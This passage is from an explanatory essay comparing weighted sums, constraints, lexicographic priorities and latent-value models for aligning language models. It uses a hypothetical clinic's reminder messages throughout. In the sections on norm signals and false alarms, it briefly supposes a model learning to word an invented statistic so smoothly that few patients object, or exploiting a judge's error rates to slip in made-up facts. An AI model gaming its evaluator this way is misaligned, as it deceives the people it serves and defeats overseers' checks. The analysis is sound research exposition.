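No single round in the table has an objection rate of 5%. If a clinic stopped after round 12, its model would always send D and break the limit. If it stopped after round 13, its model would always send A and bring in only 30% of patients. This is a simple case of a general problem. Standard alternating updates approach the solution only when averaged over many rounds, but developers deploy the last version of the model. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) aim to fix this in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*.

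Li and colleagues demonstrate the failure in a simple game where one player raises a quantity, the other lowers it, and each update takes them further from the solution. To fix this, they update the model and the multiplier twice per round. They use the first update to predict where each is heading and the second to correct the step. They prove that the last version of the model then approaches the solution, provided that training can set the probability of every response directly. For a real network, they prove only that it gets close, with a remaining gap that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

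*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for conversations with no fixed length, using people's comparisons directly instead of fitting a reward model first. This setting suits companion apps, whose users return repeatedly, better than it suits the clinic. But better convergence would not stop the clinic from sending message D, because the solution it would converge to is 75% D.

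The early rounds are a separate problem because the clinic sends D to everyone eight times before the multiplier is high enough to change anything. If it trains on real responses, patients actually receive those messages. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) imposes the stricter requirement that every version of the model run during training must meet the limits, including versions run only to collect feedback. Its method achieves this with high probability. A simpler precaution would be to start with a high multiplier and let it fall.

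The usual penalty for moving away from the model's starting point smooths the jumps between messages. Li and colleagues give the best model for a fixed λ. For the clinic, it would choose each message with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^((attendance − λ × objections)/β),

where β is the strength of that penalty. If the model starts with equal probabilities and β is 3, a 5% limit on average objections leads to about 65% D, 19% B and 15% A. B now gets a share, but only because the penalty keeps the model from abandoning it. Most patients still receive D.

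### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first method to combine constraints of this kind with training on human feedback. The team at Peking University asked crowdworkers to compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They fitted a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69% of the helpfulness judgments and 67% of the safety judgments, compared with 62% when a single judgment covered both.

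The crowdworkers also labelled each answer as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories, including misinformation and privacy violations. Dai and colleagues used these labels to set the zero point of the cost model, so that harmful answers should score above zero and safe ones below. The zero point matters for a constraint but not for a weighted sum, because adding the same amount to every cost leaves the weighted sum's ranking unchanged.

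Their cost model is closer to a norm signal than to an objection signal, because it reflects written categories rather than how the recipient feels. But it learns from what crowdworkers notice. If they couldn't check the statistic in message D, they would probably label the message safe, and the cost model would learn to do the same.

The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Judging by the ratings, people would prefer the final model's answers to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Some of the improvement may come from the new prompts and labels rather than from the constraint.

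Dai and colleagues also compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest two and the highest three improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. This is decent evidence that a good weight is hard to find by hand, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight can work, because the best solution to an average constraint is usually also the best solution for some fixed weight. The right weight may have been between the ones they tried, or changing the multiplier during training may have led to a better solution.

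### Average limits and limits on every output

Dai and colleagues originally wanted the limit to apply to every response, but they limited the average instead because it is hard to guarantee that every possible response is safe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the consequence safety compensation. Suppose a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. Similarly, the low objection rate of message A allows the clinic's mixture to include D and still meet its limit.

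They tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer, because the training algorithm had no violation to correct. They then replaced each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a safe answer counted as zero however safe it was and could no longer offset a harmful one. With this change, unsafe answers became less frequent.

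If the clinic makes the same change and applies a 5% limit to every message, A and B have no excess objections, D has 1 point and C has 25. When the clinic subtracts λ times the excess from attendance, B scores highest for every λ above 9. B's position below the line from A to D no longer matters, because A can't offset D's excess. Attendance is 36%, about five points lower than with the average limit.

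Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a rectified penalty, but they apply the maximum after averaging the costs, penalising only the amount by which the average exceeds the limit. The coefficient stays fixed, so training needs no multiplier updates and avoids the cycling in the table above. They prove that the average violation stays below any chosen amount ε if the coefficient is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. But they state that the method enforces safety on average, not for each response. With any coefficient above 3.75, the clinic would again send D to 75% of its patients.

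Pandit and colleagues say they avoided a limit on each response because training would then concentrate on the single worst violation, and such training tends to be brittle. The rectified penalty of Peng and colleagues is a compromise that averages the violations instead, so training remains practical. In theory the multiplier can rise until no violations remain, but finite training may leave a few.

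Human evaluators compared 1,172 pairs of answers and judged the model that Pandit and colleagues trained more helpful than Safe RLHF in about 54% of comparisons and more harmless in about 59%. Much of this gain may come from a better cost model, because Pandit and colleagues replaced that too. They reviewed 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model and found at least 628 safe ones that the original cost model had marked as unsafe. One of these advised a novelist's character to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. Dai and colleagues had measured the original cost model's accuracy at 85% to 96% on their own data, so the choice of prompts probably explains part of the discrepancy.

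They attribute such errors to two causes. The cost model reacted to alarming words, and it learned mainly from comparisons, which force it to rate one of two answers as worse even when both are harmless. Ten answers to a prompt give 45 comparisons but only ten safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In a clinic, a cost model like this could flag message B for naming the disease and pass D.

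### Margins for error and rare bad outputs

A model that meets its cost limit on the training data may exceed it on new requests. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add two safeguards in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. During training, they apply the limit to the average cost plus a margin that is larger when costs vary more. Afterwards, they test the model on held-out data and release it only if they can be confident that its average cost is within the limit. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

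In 30 trials that allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, the method never returned one. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur about 4% of the time. In a separate experiment with five increasingly strict limits, the method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, though the team ran each only once. The guarantee assumes that future requests resemble those in the test.

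The guarantee also concerns the cost model's scores, and it isn't clear that a score below zero means an answer is safe. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores. They didn't use the safety labels that Safe RLHF used to set the zero point.

To establish with 90% confidence that the clinic's true objection rate is below 5%, the measured rate in a test on 1,000 patients would have to be about 4.2% or less. A mixture of A and D that averages 4.2% is 55% D. Fewer patients receive the false message, but only because the margin makes the limit stricter.

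*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. At every level of cost, the trained model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed that level. The method's answers were less harmful than Safe RLHF's and similarly helpful. The constraint's effect depends heavily on the reference model. If the clinic's reference model always sends B, the trained model can't send C or D, and its best choice is B. If the reference model sends each message a quarter of the time, the trained model can send D to half the patients, because half of the reference model's messages have objection rates above 4%.

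### Applying the limit without retraining

A developer can also apply a multiplier when the model is in use, by generating several responses and sending the one with the best combined score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the multiplier from a small set of prompts. In the paper's theoretical model, the average cost never increases as the multiplier rises, so a simple search finds the value at which the limit just holds.

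With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the estimated multiplier was 0.6. Using this value to choose the best of several responses gave the best balance among the methods that needed no retraining, but Safe RLHF had the best balance overall. Choosing responses this way is therefore a reasonable option for a developer who expects the limit to change often and wants to avoid retraining each time, but probably not the best one for a developer who can retrain.

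Changing the multiplier made a clear difference according to separate reward and cost models, but almost none according to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, so both of its ratings seem to have measured overall quality. A developer who wants to trade two signals against each other should check that the judge can tell them apart.

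If all four messages are always among the candidates, the clinic also can't reach an average of 5% by adjusting λ, because the system sends D to everyone when λ is below 3.75 and A to everyone when it is above. The smallest λ that respects the limit brings in 30% of patients, fewer than B would. Random variation in the candidates would make the switch from D to A more gradual.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a limit on individual responses instead. Their method tracks how close a response is to its safety limits while the model is writing it, and steers the rest to stay within them. They prove that the response is then safe with a probability approaching one. In the clinic, such a limit would lead to B if the system could predict objections accurately.

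### When neither signal measures the violation

A limit on each message's objection rate selects B partly by luck. It excludes D because 6% of patients object to it, not because its statistic is false. With a 6% limit, the clinic would send D to everyone. It would also do so with a 5% limit if the model learned to phrase the lie so smoothly that only 4% objected. Training would favour that version because it would keep D's attendance rate and avoid the penalty.

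The result changes once the clinic checks facts separately and removes D before comparing the rest.

| Method | With all four messages | With D barred |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | D if w is below 3.75, otherwise A | C if w is below 0.23, B between 0.23 and 3, A above 3 |
| Average objections of at most 5% | 75% D and 25% A (41.25% attendance) | 96% B and 4% C (36.2% attendance) |
| At most 5% objections to every message | B (36% attendance) | B (36% attendance) |

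B now scores highest across a wide range of weights, the largest about 13 times the smallest, so the clinic doesn't need a precise estimate of how bad an objection is. Most of the weighted sum's problems came from leaving out the norm signal. The average limit still permits a few violations, since about one patient in 26 receives the graphic message, but patients no longer receive lies.

The clinic could also keep D in the comparison and subtract a penalty for inventing facts, as the courtroom experiment did for each forbidden strategy. B beats D if the penalty is larger than 9 − 2w, so 9 points would be enough for any positive w. But if the check caught only 60% of some kind of invented fact, the clinic would need 15 points. A more effective lie would need a larger penalty. A fixed penalty therefore works only if the developer has anticipated how much a response can gain by breaking the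 rule.

With a constraint on violations, nobody has to guess this amount, because the multiplier rises until the limit is met. Girgis and colleagues make such limits easy to state by scoring each output 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the limit on the average score is the permitted share of violations. If that share is zero, no output may break the rule, since no output can have a negative score to offset a violation.

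False alarms make the limit hard to set. The clinic's judge catches 90% of invented facts but also flags 8% of honest drafts, so even a perfectly honest model would exceed a limit of zero. The multiplier would keep rising, and training would increasingly punish whatever triggers false alarms. If the clinic raises the limit to 8% to allow for false alarms, the model could learn to write honest drafts that the judge flags only 2% of the time. It could then invent facts in nearly 7% of drafts and still meet the limit.

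### The case for weights

Constraints aren't always better than a weighted sum. A weighted sum needs no multiplier updates, doesn't cycle, and is easy to rerun with different weights to see how the output changes. It also makes the trade-off explicit. If the clinic values a visit at $10 and patients would pay $5 to avoid a message they object to, w is 0.5, and anyone who disagrees can dispute either figure.

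A limit also implies a weight on objections, but nobody chooses that weight. With all four messages available, limiting average objections to 5% implies that avoiding one objection is worth 3.75 visits. If D is barred, the same limit implies that it is worth 0.23 visits. The implied weight changes because the clinic has fewer messages to choose from, even though its view of objections is the same.

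Limits also treat similar messages very differently. Under a 5% limit on every message, a message with 5.1% objections and 60% attendance would lose to B, and a version of B with only 1% objections would score no higher than B. Objections come in degrees, which a weighted penalty reflects better than a cut-off does. Even compensation can be reasonable, since a clinic might accept a few more complaints about one letter in exchange for fewer about another.

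The clinic could combine the methods by setting w at 0.5 and rejecting any message that more than 10% of patients object to. With D barred, this selects B, and the weighted score still favors a version of B that fewer patients object to. The 10% ceiling would matter if a new graphic message brought in 60% of patients and 30% objected to it. That message would score 45 to B's 34, so the weighted sum alone would select it.

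## Putting one signal strictly before another

With a weighted sum, enough extra visits can outweigh any number of objections, or even an invented fact. A clinic that thinks no number of visits could justify a lie needs a rule that prevents this, such as lexicographic priority. Under this rule, a lower-ranked signal only breaks ties on the signals above it, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match.

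### Why no exchange rate is large enough

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the formal definition. Let option u have the scores u₁, u₂ and so on, in order of priority, and let option v have the scores v₁, v₂ and so on. Then u ranks above v if, for some k,

u₁ = v₁, …, uₖ₋₁ = vₖ₋₁, and uₖ > vₖ.

Suppose the clinic wants to minimize objections first and maximize attendance second, and scores each message as attendance − w × objections. Attendance can differ by up to 100 points, so w must be above 100 for a message with one point fewer objections to always score higher. If objection rates can differ by a tenth of a point, w must be above 1,000, and if they can differ by a thousandth, above 100,000. Because there is no smallest possible difference, no finite w can guarantee that the message with fewer objections scores higher.

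A weighted sum with a large enough finite weight on the first signal gives it strict priority if that signal changes only in steps of some minimum size and the second has a limited range. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, prove a version of this for models that should put harmlessness before helpfulness. The weight has to exceed the largest possible gap in the second signal divided by the smallest gap in the first. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, any weight above 9 is enough. The clinic's ban on made-up facts is a yes-or-no signal, so subtracting more than 100 points from the attendance score of each dishonest message would rank every honest message above every dishonest one.

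### The assumption that strict priority drops

The usual argument for a single score comes from expected-utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's choices between gambles maximise the average of one number if and only if their preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
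- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Continuity is the condition that even a terrible outcome becomes an acceptable risk once its probability is low enough, and strict priority violates it. As Shakerinava and colleagues explain, Hausner showed in 1954 that people who meet the other three conditions still maximise expected utility, but their utility may be a ranked list of numbers instead of one number.

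Hausner's theorem leaves open how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues add a condition called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. They prove that the list then needs only two numbers. The first depends only on the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and the second is ordinary expected utility. They extend the result to sequences of decisions, assuming that past events don't change a person's preferences about the future.

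If the clinic treats an invented fact as the unsafe outcome, a model that invents a fact in one draft per million and brings in 30% of patients would rank above a model that does so in one draft per 900,000 and brings in 45%. Every language model has some chance of inventing a fact, so attendance would hardly ever affect the ranking. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

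Strict priority does satisfy Independence, but a limit on average objections violates it. Under a 5% limit, the clinic prefers B to D because D exceeds the limit, with 6% objections. Suppose the clinic instead sends A to half its patients and either B or D to the rest. The mixture with D has 4% objections and 37.5% attendance, and the one with B has 3% and 33%. Both meet the limit, so the clinic now prefers the mixture with D for its higher attendance. This is why constrained training can end in a mixture of messages. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under strict priority, with standard assumptions, at least one best policy makes the same choice every time a given situation arises.

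### Ranking the clinic's messages

The clinic can get any of its four messages by changing the order of its priorities.

| Order of priorities | Message selected |
|---|---|
| Fewest objections, then attendance | A (plain) |
| Attendance, then fewest objections | D (invented statistic) |
| Objections up to 5% count as tied, then attendance | B (informative) |
| No invented facts, then attendance | C (graphic but true) |
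| No invented facts, then objections up to 5% count as tied, then attendance | B (informative) |

In the first two rows, the second signal makes no difference because no two messages tie on the first signal. The clinic sends A instead of B, giving up six visits per hundred patients to avoid two objections. It would have to give up the same six visits even to avoid one objection in a million.

The third row uses a thresholded priority. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines this by capping each higher-priority signal at its threshold. For the clinic, any objection rate below 5% counts as 5%. A and B tie at 5%, ahead of D at 6% and C at 30%, so attendance decides between A and B.

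A thresholded priority differs from a constraint only when no option meets the limit. If the clinic allowed 1% objections, a constraint would have no solution, but a thresholded priority would select A, which comes closest. Tercan and Prabhu note that when every threshold can be met, the order of the thresholded signals stops mattering and the problem becomes an ordinary constrained one. So if the clinic applied its 5% threshold to average objections instead of to each message, it would again send D to 75% of patients.

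Tercan and Prabhu also distinguish a threshold, such as "I need to get there in 30 minutes", from a slack, such as "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". A has the lowest objection rate, 2%, so a slack of three percentage points would set the cut-off at 5% and also select B. But if the model wrote a fifth message with no objections and 10% attendance, the cut-off would fall to 3% and the clinic would switch from B to A, although neither message had changed.

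Slack causes worse trouble when a judge compares messages two at a time. Suppose the judge treats objection rates within three points of each other as tied. B then beats A and D beats B on attendance, but A beats D because its objection rate is four points lower. These preferences are circular, so a model trained on such comparisons would have no consistent ranking to learn. A fixed threshold avoids this problem.

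### How noise affects a strict order

The clinic has to estimate its objection rates from a sample. If it sends A and B to 200 patients each, it should expect about four objections to A and eight to B. But by chance, A will draw more objections than B about 9% of the time and the same number about 6% of the time. If the clinic breaks ties with a coin toss, it will rank the two messages wrongly about one time in eight. Under a strict order, one extra objection in 200 is enough to decide the ranking, although it would barely change a weighted sum.

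More data corrects the order of A and B but makes exact ties in objection rate rarer, and attendance counts only when there is a tie. If two messages have the same true objection rate of 4%, attendance should decide between them. Their measured rates will be equal about 10% of the time with 200 recipients each, but only about 1.4% of the time with 10,000 each. Chance differences in objections would then decide nearly every such comparison, and the clinic would ignore attendance.

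Thresholds work better with large samples. With 200 recipients, B would exceed the 5% limit by chance about 18% of the time, and D would meet it by chance about a third of the time. With 2,000 recipients, these errors fall to about 1% and 3%. A clinic that uses a threshold can therefore make fewer errors by running a larger trial, as long as no message has a true rate very close to the limit.

### Learning with ranked goals

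*Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) introduced thresholded priorities to reinforcement learning. Its example is a donkey between two plates of food. If the donkey goes to eat from one plate, someone may steal the food on the other. The donkey's first priority is to eat enough to survive, and its second is to lose as few plates as possible. Food counts only up to a critical amount, so all plans that keep the donkey alive tie on food, and the one with the fewest thefts is preferred.

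Their algorithm estimates the value of each action from the estimated values of the situations that may follow it. To keep the calculation simple, it caps those later values before averaging them. Suppose the donkey needs 5 units of food, and a plan leads to 10 units or none with equal probability. The average is 5, so the plan meets the requirement. But the algorithm caps the 10 at 5 first and gets an average of 2.5, so it rejects the plan. Gábor and colleagues warned that this approximation could lose the best solutions. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Li and Czarnecki describe this capping as treating an inequality as an equation. They instead estimated the uncapped values and applied the priorities only when choosing an action.

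That did not remove the underlying difficulty. These algorithms adapt ordinary Q-learning, which relies on the Bellman equation to build the best long-term plan from the best choice at each step. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the equation does not hold for thresholded priorities. One reason is that the best next step can depend on what the system has already earned. Suppose a sales chatbot must earn 5 points of customer satisfaction in a conversation before sales count. Once it has earned them, it should turn to sales, but an algorithm that counts only future rewards would keep trying to earn another 5 points. Tercan and Prabhu also found that such algorithms can fail when the first priority is to reach a goal and the others concern the route.

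These failures matter more for companion apps and sales conversations than for the clinic, which scores each letter once. Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy directly. Each update improves the highest-ranked goal still below its threshold, after removing any part of the update that would harm goals ranked above it. They demonstrated this only on small benchmark problems.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, returned to strict priorities without thresholds. One family of algorithms keeps the actions whose estimated value on the first signal is within a small tolerance of the best, then compares those on the second signal, and so on. They prove that this reaches the right policy if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' values, but one generally can't know that gap in advance. The other family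 maximises the first signal, then uses Lagrange multipliers to hold it near that level while improving the next.

Skalse and colleagues tested both families on tasks that put safety before performance. In one, an agent had to cross a grid with unsafe squares while random pushes sometimes moved it off course. The safest algorithm never earned reward. Two of their other algorithms earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the constrained methods, so strict priority can be useful in practice.

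In another task, a car had to cross a busy junction. With every algorithm, the car collided about as often as one that acted at random, but it still learned to reach its destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the algorithm improves on the second goal when the first is too hard. But this is a bad way for a car to fail. If training can't improve the safety signal, all the available policies look tied on safety, so the algorithm pursues performance as though safety had already been dealt with.

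### Harmlessness before helpfulness

Huang and colleagues propose Self-Priority Alignment, a method for training language models to put harmlessness strictly before helpfulness. It uses no human labels. Instead, the model writes several answers to a risky question, scores each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then writes an improved answer. Training favours the more harmless of two answers, or the more helpful one if they tie on harmlessness.

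Two details of the method weaken this priority. Huang and colleagues keep a question only if the improved answer scores higher than all the others on both measures, so the two measures never conflict in comparisons with the improved answer. They also give more weight to pairs with a larger difference in total score. If one answer is two points more harmless and two points less helpful than another, the totals are equal and the pair has no weight, even though the priority is meant to settle this kind of conflict.

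Their results also show how much a strict choice depends on the judge. The table gives two AI judges' average scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WildGuard, a set of safety-testing prompts.

| Version of the model | Harmless / helpful, judged by GPT-4o | Harmless / helpful, judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.22 / 6.09 | 6.80 / 5.94 |
| Trained to imitate the preferred answers | 9.79 / 3.20 | 7.46 / 6.42 |
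| Self-Priority Alignment | 8.85 / 6.22 | 8.22 / 6.40 |

A developer who puts harmlessness strictly before helpfulness would have to choose the imitation model by GPT-4o's scores, despite its very low helpfulness, but Self-Priority Alignment by Claude's scores. If the developer instead sets a minimum harmlessness score, the choice depends on that minimum. With GPT-4o as the judge, a minimum of 8.5 selects Self-Priority Alignment and a minimum of 9 selects the imitation model. Huang and colleagues define their goal using a threshold but do not use one when choosing pairs.

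The method improved both scores over the original model, according to both judges. On another set of prompts, it matched the best weighted combination on harmlessness (9.90) and scored higher on helpfulness (7.14 against 6.17). This is reasonable evidence that the training works, but not that it enforces a strict priority.

### Correct answers before short ones

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, start with several expert models, each trained for a different goal. A student model writes answers to mathematics problems and learns to match an expert's word choices on its own text. The method has two steps:

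1. Routing chooses the expert. The system checks each answer against the goals in order of priority, and the first goal it falls short on determines the expert. A wrong answer goes to the expert on correctness, however short it is. An answer that passes every check leaves the student almost unchanged.
2. Projection edits the expert's correction. At each word, the system compares the correction with those that the higher-priority experts would make, and removes any part that opposes them.

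Suppose the conciseness expert's correction is (2, −1) and the correctness expert's is (0, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives −1, and the negative sign means that the two corrections conflict. Projection removes the part of the conciseness correction that opposes the correctness correction, leaving (2, 0). If the sum had been zero or positive, the conciseness correction would have stayed as it was.

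In the first test, the priorities were correctness, quality of reasoning and conciseness. Jang and colleagues found that the student achieved about 103% of the best expert's improvement over the original model in correctness, 103% in reasoning and 47% in conciseness. Reinforcement learning on an equally weighted sum cut accuracy from 71% to 56% and shortened answers to less than half their length. Most of the damage came from a poor choice of weights, since a weight of 25 on correctness brought accuracy back to 70% and kept 90% of the gain in conciseness.

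The second test had four experts and five goals. The table compares the full method with two simpler versions and with reinforcement learning on a summed reward that excludes the other rewards when the answer is wrong.

| Goal, in order of priority | Full method | Routing only | Random routing | Sum that requires a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91% | 54% | −54% | 57% |
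| Correct reasoning | 89% | 70% | −2% | 56% |
| Checking the answer | −7% | −18% | −40% | 3% |
| Efficient reasoning | −2% | 4% | 54% | 31% |
| Conciseness | 28% | 40% | 76% | 25% |

The full method protected the top two goals best, but the third and fourth ended slightly below where they started. The percentages also make small differences look large. Accuracy was 74.8% with the full method and 73.4% with the conditional sum. Projection's apparent gain in correctness, from 54% to 91%, is less than twice its standard error, and Jang and colleagues trained each version in this test only once. The evidence that routing beats random assignment is much stronger.

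As the list gets longer, training reaches the goals at the end less often. If answers passed each check 70% of the time, independently, only 24% would reach the fifth check, and 7% would fail it and go to its expert. Jang and colleagues call this starvation and suggest guaranteeing each expert a minimum share of answers. That would help the lower goals by making the priority less strict.

### A formula that reverses its priorities

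*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a model trained to write research proposals. A judge gives each proposal 1 or 0 on nine items. Five are primary, including feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, including writing and length. The researchers call their reward lexicographic:

- If the proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets.
- Otherwise, its reward is the number of all items it meets.

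The formula does not preserve the intended order. A proposal that meets three primary and four secondary items scores 7, while one that meets all five primary items scores 5. Secondary items stop counting, even as a tie-break, once a proposal meets four primary items, so the first proposal's reward would fall from 7 to 4 if it met one more primary item.

Because the scores are whole numbers and there are only four secondary items, 5 × primary items + secondary items gives a lexicographic order. The first proposal would score 19, a proposal with four primary items at least 20, and one with all five at least 25.

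The researchers take the model's weak results on innovation and length as evidence that the priorities worked. But even after revision, its proposals met only about 3.2 of the five primary items on average, so many must have fallen below the cut-off, where the formula gives length as much weight as feasibility. The revised proposals also scored slightly higher on innovation than the untrained model's, 0.47 against 0.41. The model did improve on the primary items, but the formula doesn't contain a strict priority, so these results can't be credited to one.

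### Protection, lost benefit and arbitrary limits

Strict priority protects the clinic from lies however persuasive they become. With a fixed penalty, the clinic could still choose D if its attendance rose far enough, but with the ban ranked first, even 100% attendance would not get D chosen. Some developers' absolute rules have the same form. But the protection depends entirely on the judge catching the lie. If the judge misses D's invented statistic, D ties with the honest messages on the ban, and the clinic selects it for its attendance.

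The clinic also shouldn't rank messages by the judge's estimated probability of an invented fact. A reminder that gives only a date and a place has almost no room for invented facts, so it would always rank above an informative one by a tiny margin, and the clinic would lose the explanations that help patients decide to come. A yes-or-no verdict avoids this, but the clinic then has to choose a cut-off.

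How much an arbitrary threshold matters depends on which messages lie near it. Without the ban, moving the objection limit from 5% to 6% changes the choice from B to D. If the clinic applies the ban first, any limit from 4% to just under 30% selects B, so the clinic doesn't have to justify choosing exactly 5%. A limit of 3.9% would select A and lose six visits per hundred patients.

A threshold also ignores differences between objection rates below it, as a limit on every message does. The clinic could avoid this by putting only the ban strictly first and choosing among the honest messages with a weighted sum, which selects B across a wide range of weights.

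## Treating the signals as evidence of one hidden value

A clinic that uses weights, limits or rankings has to decide how to compare attendance with objections. With latent-variable aggregation, it instead scores each message by the probability that the message was valuable to the patient, given, for example, that she attended and didn't object. The clinic can't observe that value, so it infers the probability from what patients do.

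*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) applied this method to Twitter. The method comes from the social sciences, where researchers use observable facts to estimate things they can't observe, such as quality of life or political ideology.

### An anchor for value

Twitter sent notifications recommending tweets, for instance by telling a user that several people had just liked one. Users could open the notification, reply to the tweet, share it, linger on it or turn notifications off. Each of these behaviours is some evidence of whether the user valued the tweet, but it isn't obvious how strong. Milli and colleagues set V = 1 if the user valued the notification and V = 0 otherwise, and tried to estimate P(V = 1 | everything the user did).

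Records of behaviour alone don't determine what V means, so the developer also has to assume how one observed behaviour, called the anchor, relates to V. The team chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody clicks it on a tweet they value. They note that favouriting would be a poor anchor, because people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

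- Sensitivity: whatever else users did, those who value a tweet and those who don't click the button at different rates.
- No later effects: clicking the button doesn't influence any of the other behaviours in the model.
- Constant meaning: a click on the button is equally strong evidence about V whatever led up to it, such as opening the notification first.

To see how these assumptions reveal V, take all the users who behaved in a certain way, for instance by replying. Let v be the unknown share of them who valued the tweet. Suppose that users who value a tweet click the button at rate s₁ and users who don't click it at rate s₀. The group's overall rate, r, is then

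r = v × s₁ + (1 − v) × s₀, which gives v = (s₀ − r)/(s₀ − s₁).

The clinic could correct for its judge's errors in the same way, with the judge in place of the button. Sensitivity guarantees that the formula never divides by zero. Because nobody clicks the button on a tweet they value, s₁ is zero and the formula becomes v = 1 − r/s₀. If 1% of users who don't value a tweet click the button, but only 0.2% of all users who replied do, then 80% of the repliers valued it.

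The other two assumptions make s₀ easier to find. It can depend only on what leads up to the button, such as opening the notification, so the team needed to know how often people open tweets they value and how often they open tweets they don't. They also needed the overall share of valued tweets, which they set at 50%.

They estimated the opening rates by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users opened 2% of the random notifications and 5% of the chosen ones, for example, they must have opened 8% of the ones they valued, because the average of 2% and 8% is 5%.

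Milli and colleagues call this a rough estimate and warn that it could count part of the old engagement reward as value. If Twitter had trained the algorithm to get clicks, users would click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value. A clinic would make the same mistake if it compared random reminders with ones selected for high attendance, because it would be assuming that attendance indicates value before looking at any complaints.

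### What the Twitter test found

The team fitted the model to three days of data on these notifications, from millions of users. They compared three versions, which differ in how the behaviours depend on one another. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued the tweet, given each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Behaviours unrelated once V is known | Required steps included | Full model |
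|---|---|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicked the notification | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourited the tweet | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Shared the tweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingered for over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

A probability can't be negative, so the negative figures mean that some of the assumptions are false. The simplest version fails badly because behaviours depend on one another in ways that have nothing to do with value. For example, a user has to open a tweet before replying to it.

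The second version includes steps that Twitter requires, but most behaviours still lower the estimated probability that the user valued the tweet below the initial 0.5. The team found that users often clicked or opened a notification before they clicked "See less often", probably to check what it was, so opening a notification looked like a sign of dislike. The full model adds this link, and the estimates become plausible.

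The full model can also weigh combinations of behaviour. If a user spends a long time in the app after opening a notification from the phone's home screen, the probability of value is 0.91. If the long stay follows a click from inside the app, the probability is only 0.64, presumably because the user was already there. An ordinary weighted sum can't make this distinction, because it gives time in the app the same weight in both cases.

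All this is weak evidence that the model measures value. Milli and colleagues checked only whether the estimates matched their expectations, such as that sharing a tweet is a stronger sign of value than clicking on it. They also added the missing link after seeing that the earlier results were implausible, so the full model's plausible results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

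They describe stronger tests, such as comparing the estimates with users' own answers about what they value, or checking whether more people complain after the platform starts ranking by the new score, but they didn't report results for either. Some of the estimates also look doubtful. The model estimates a 93% probability that a user values a tweet they reply to, but people also reply because they are angry, and a later audit found that Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier tweets.

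### Scoring the clinic's messages

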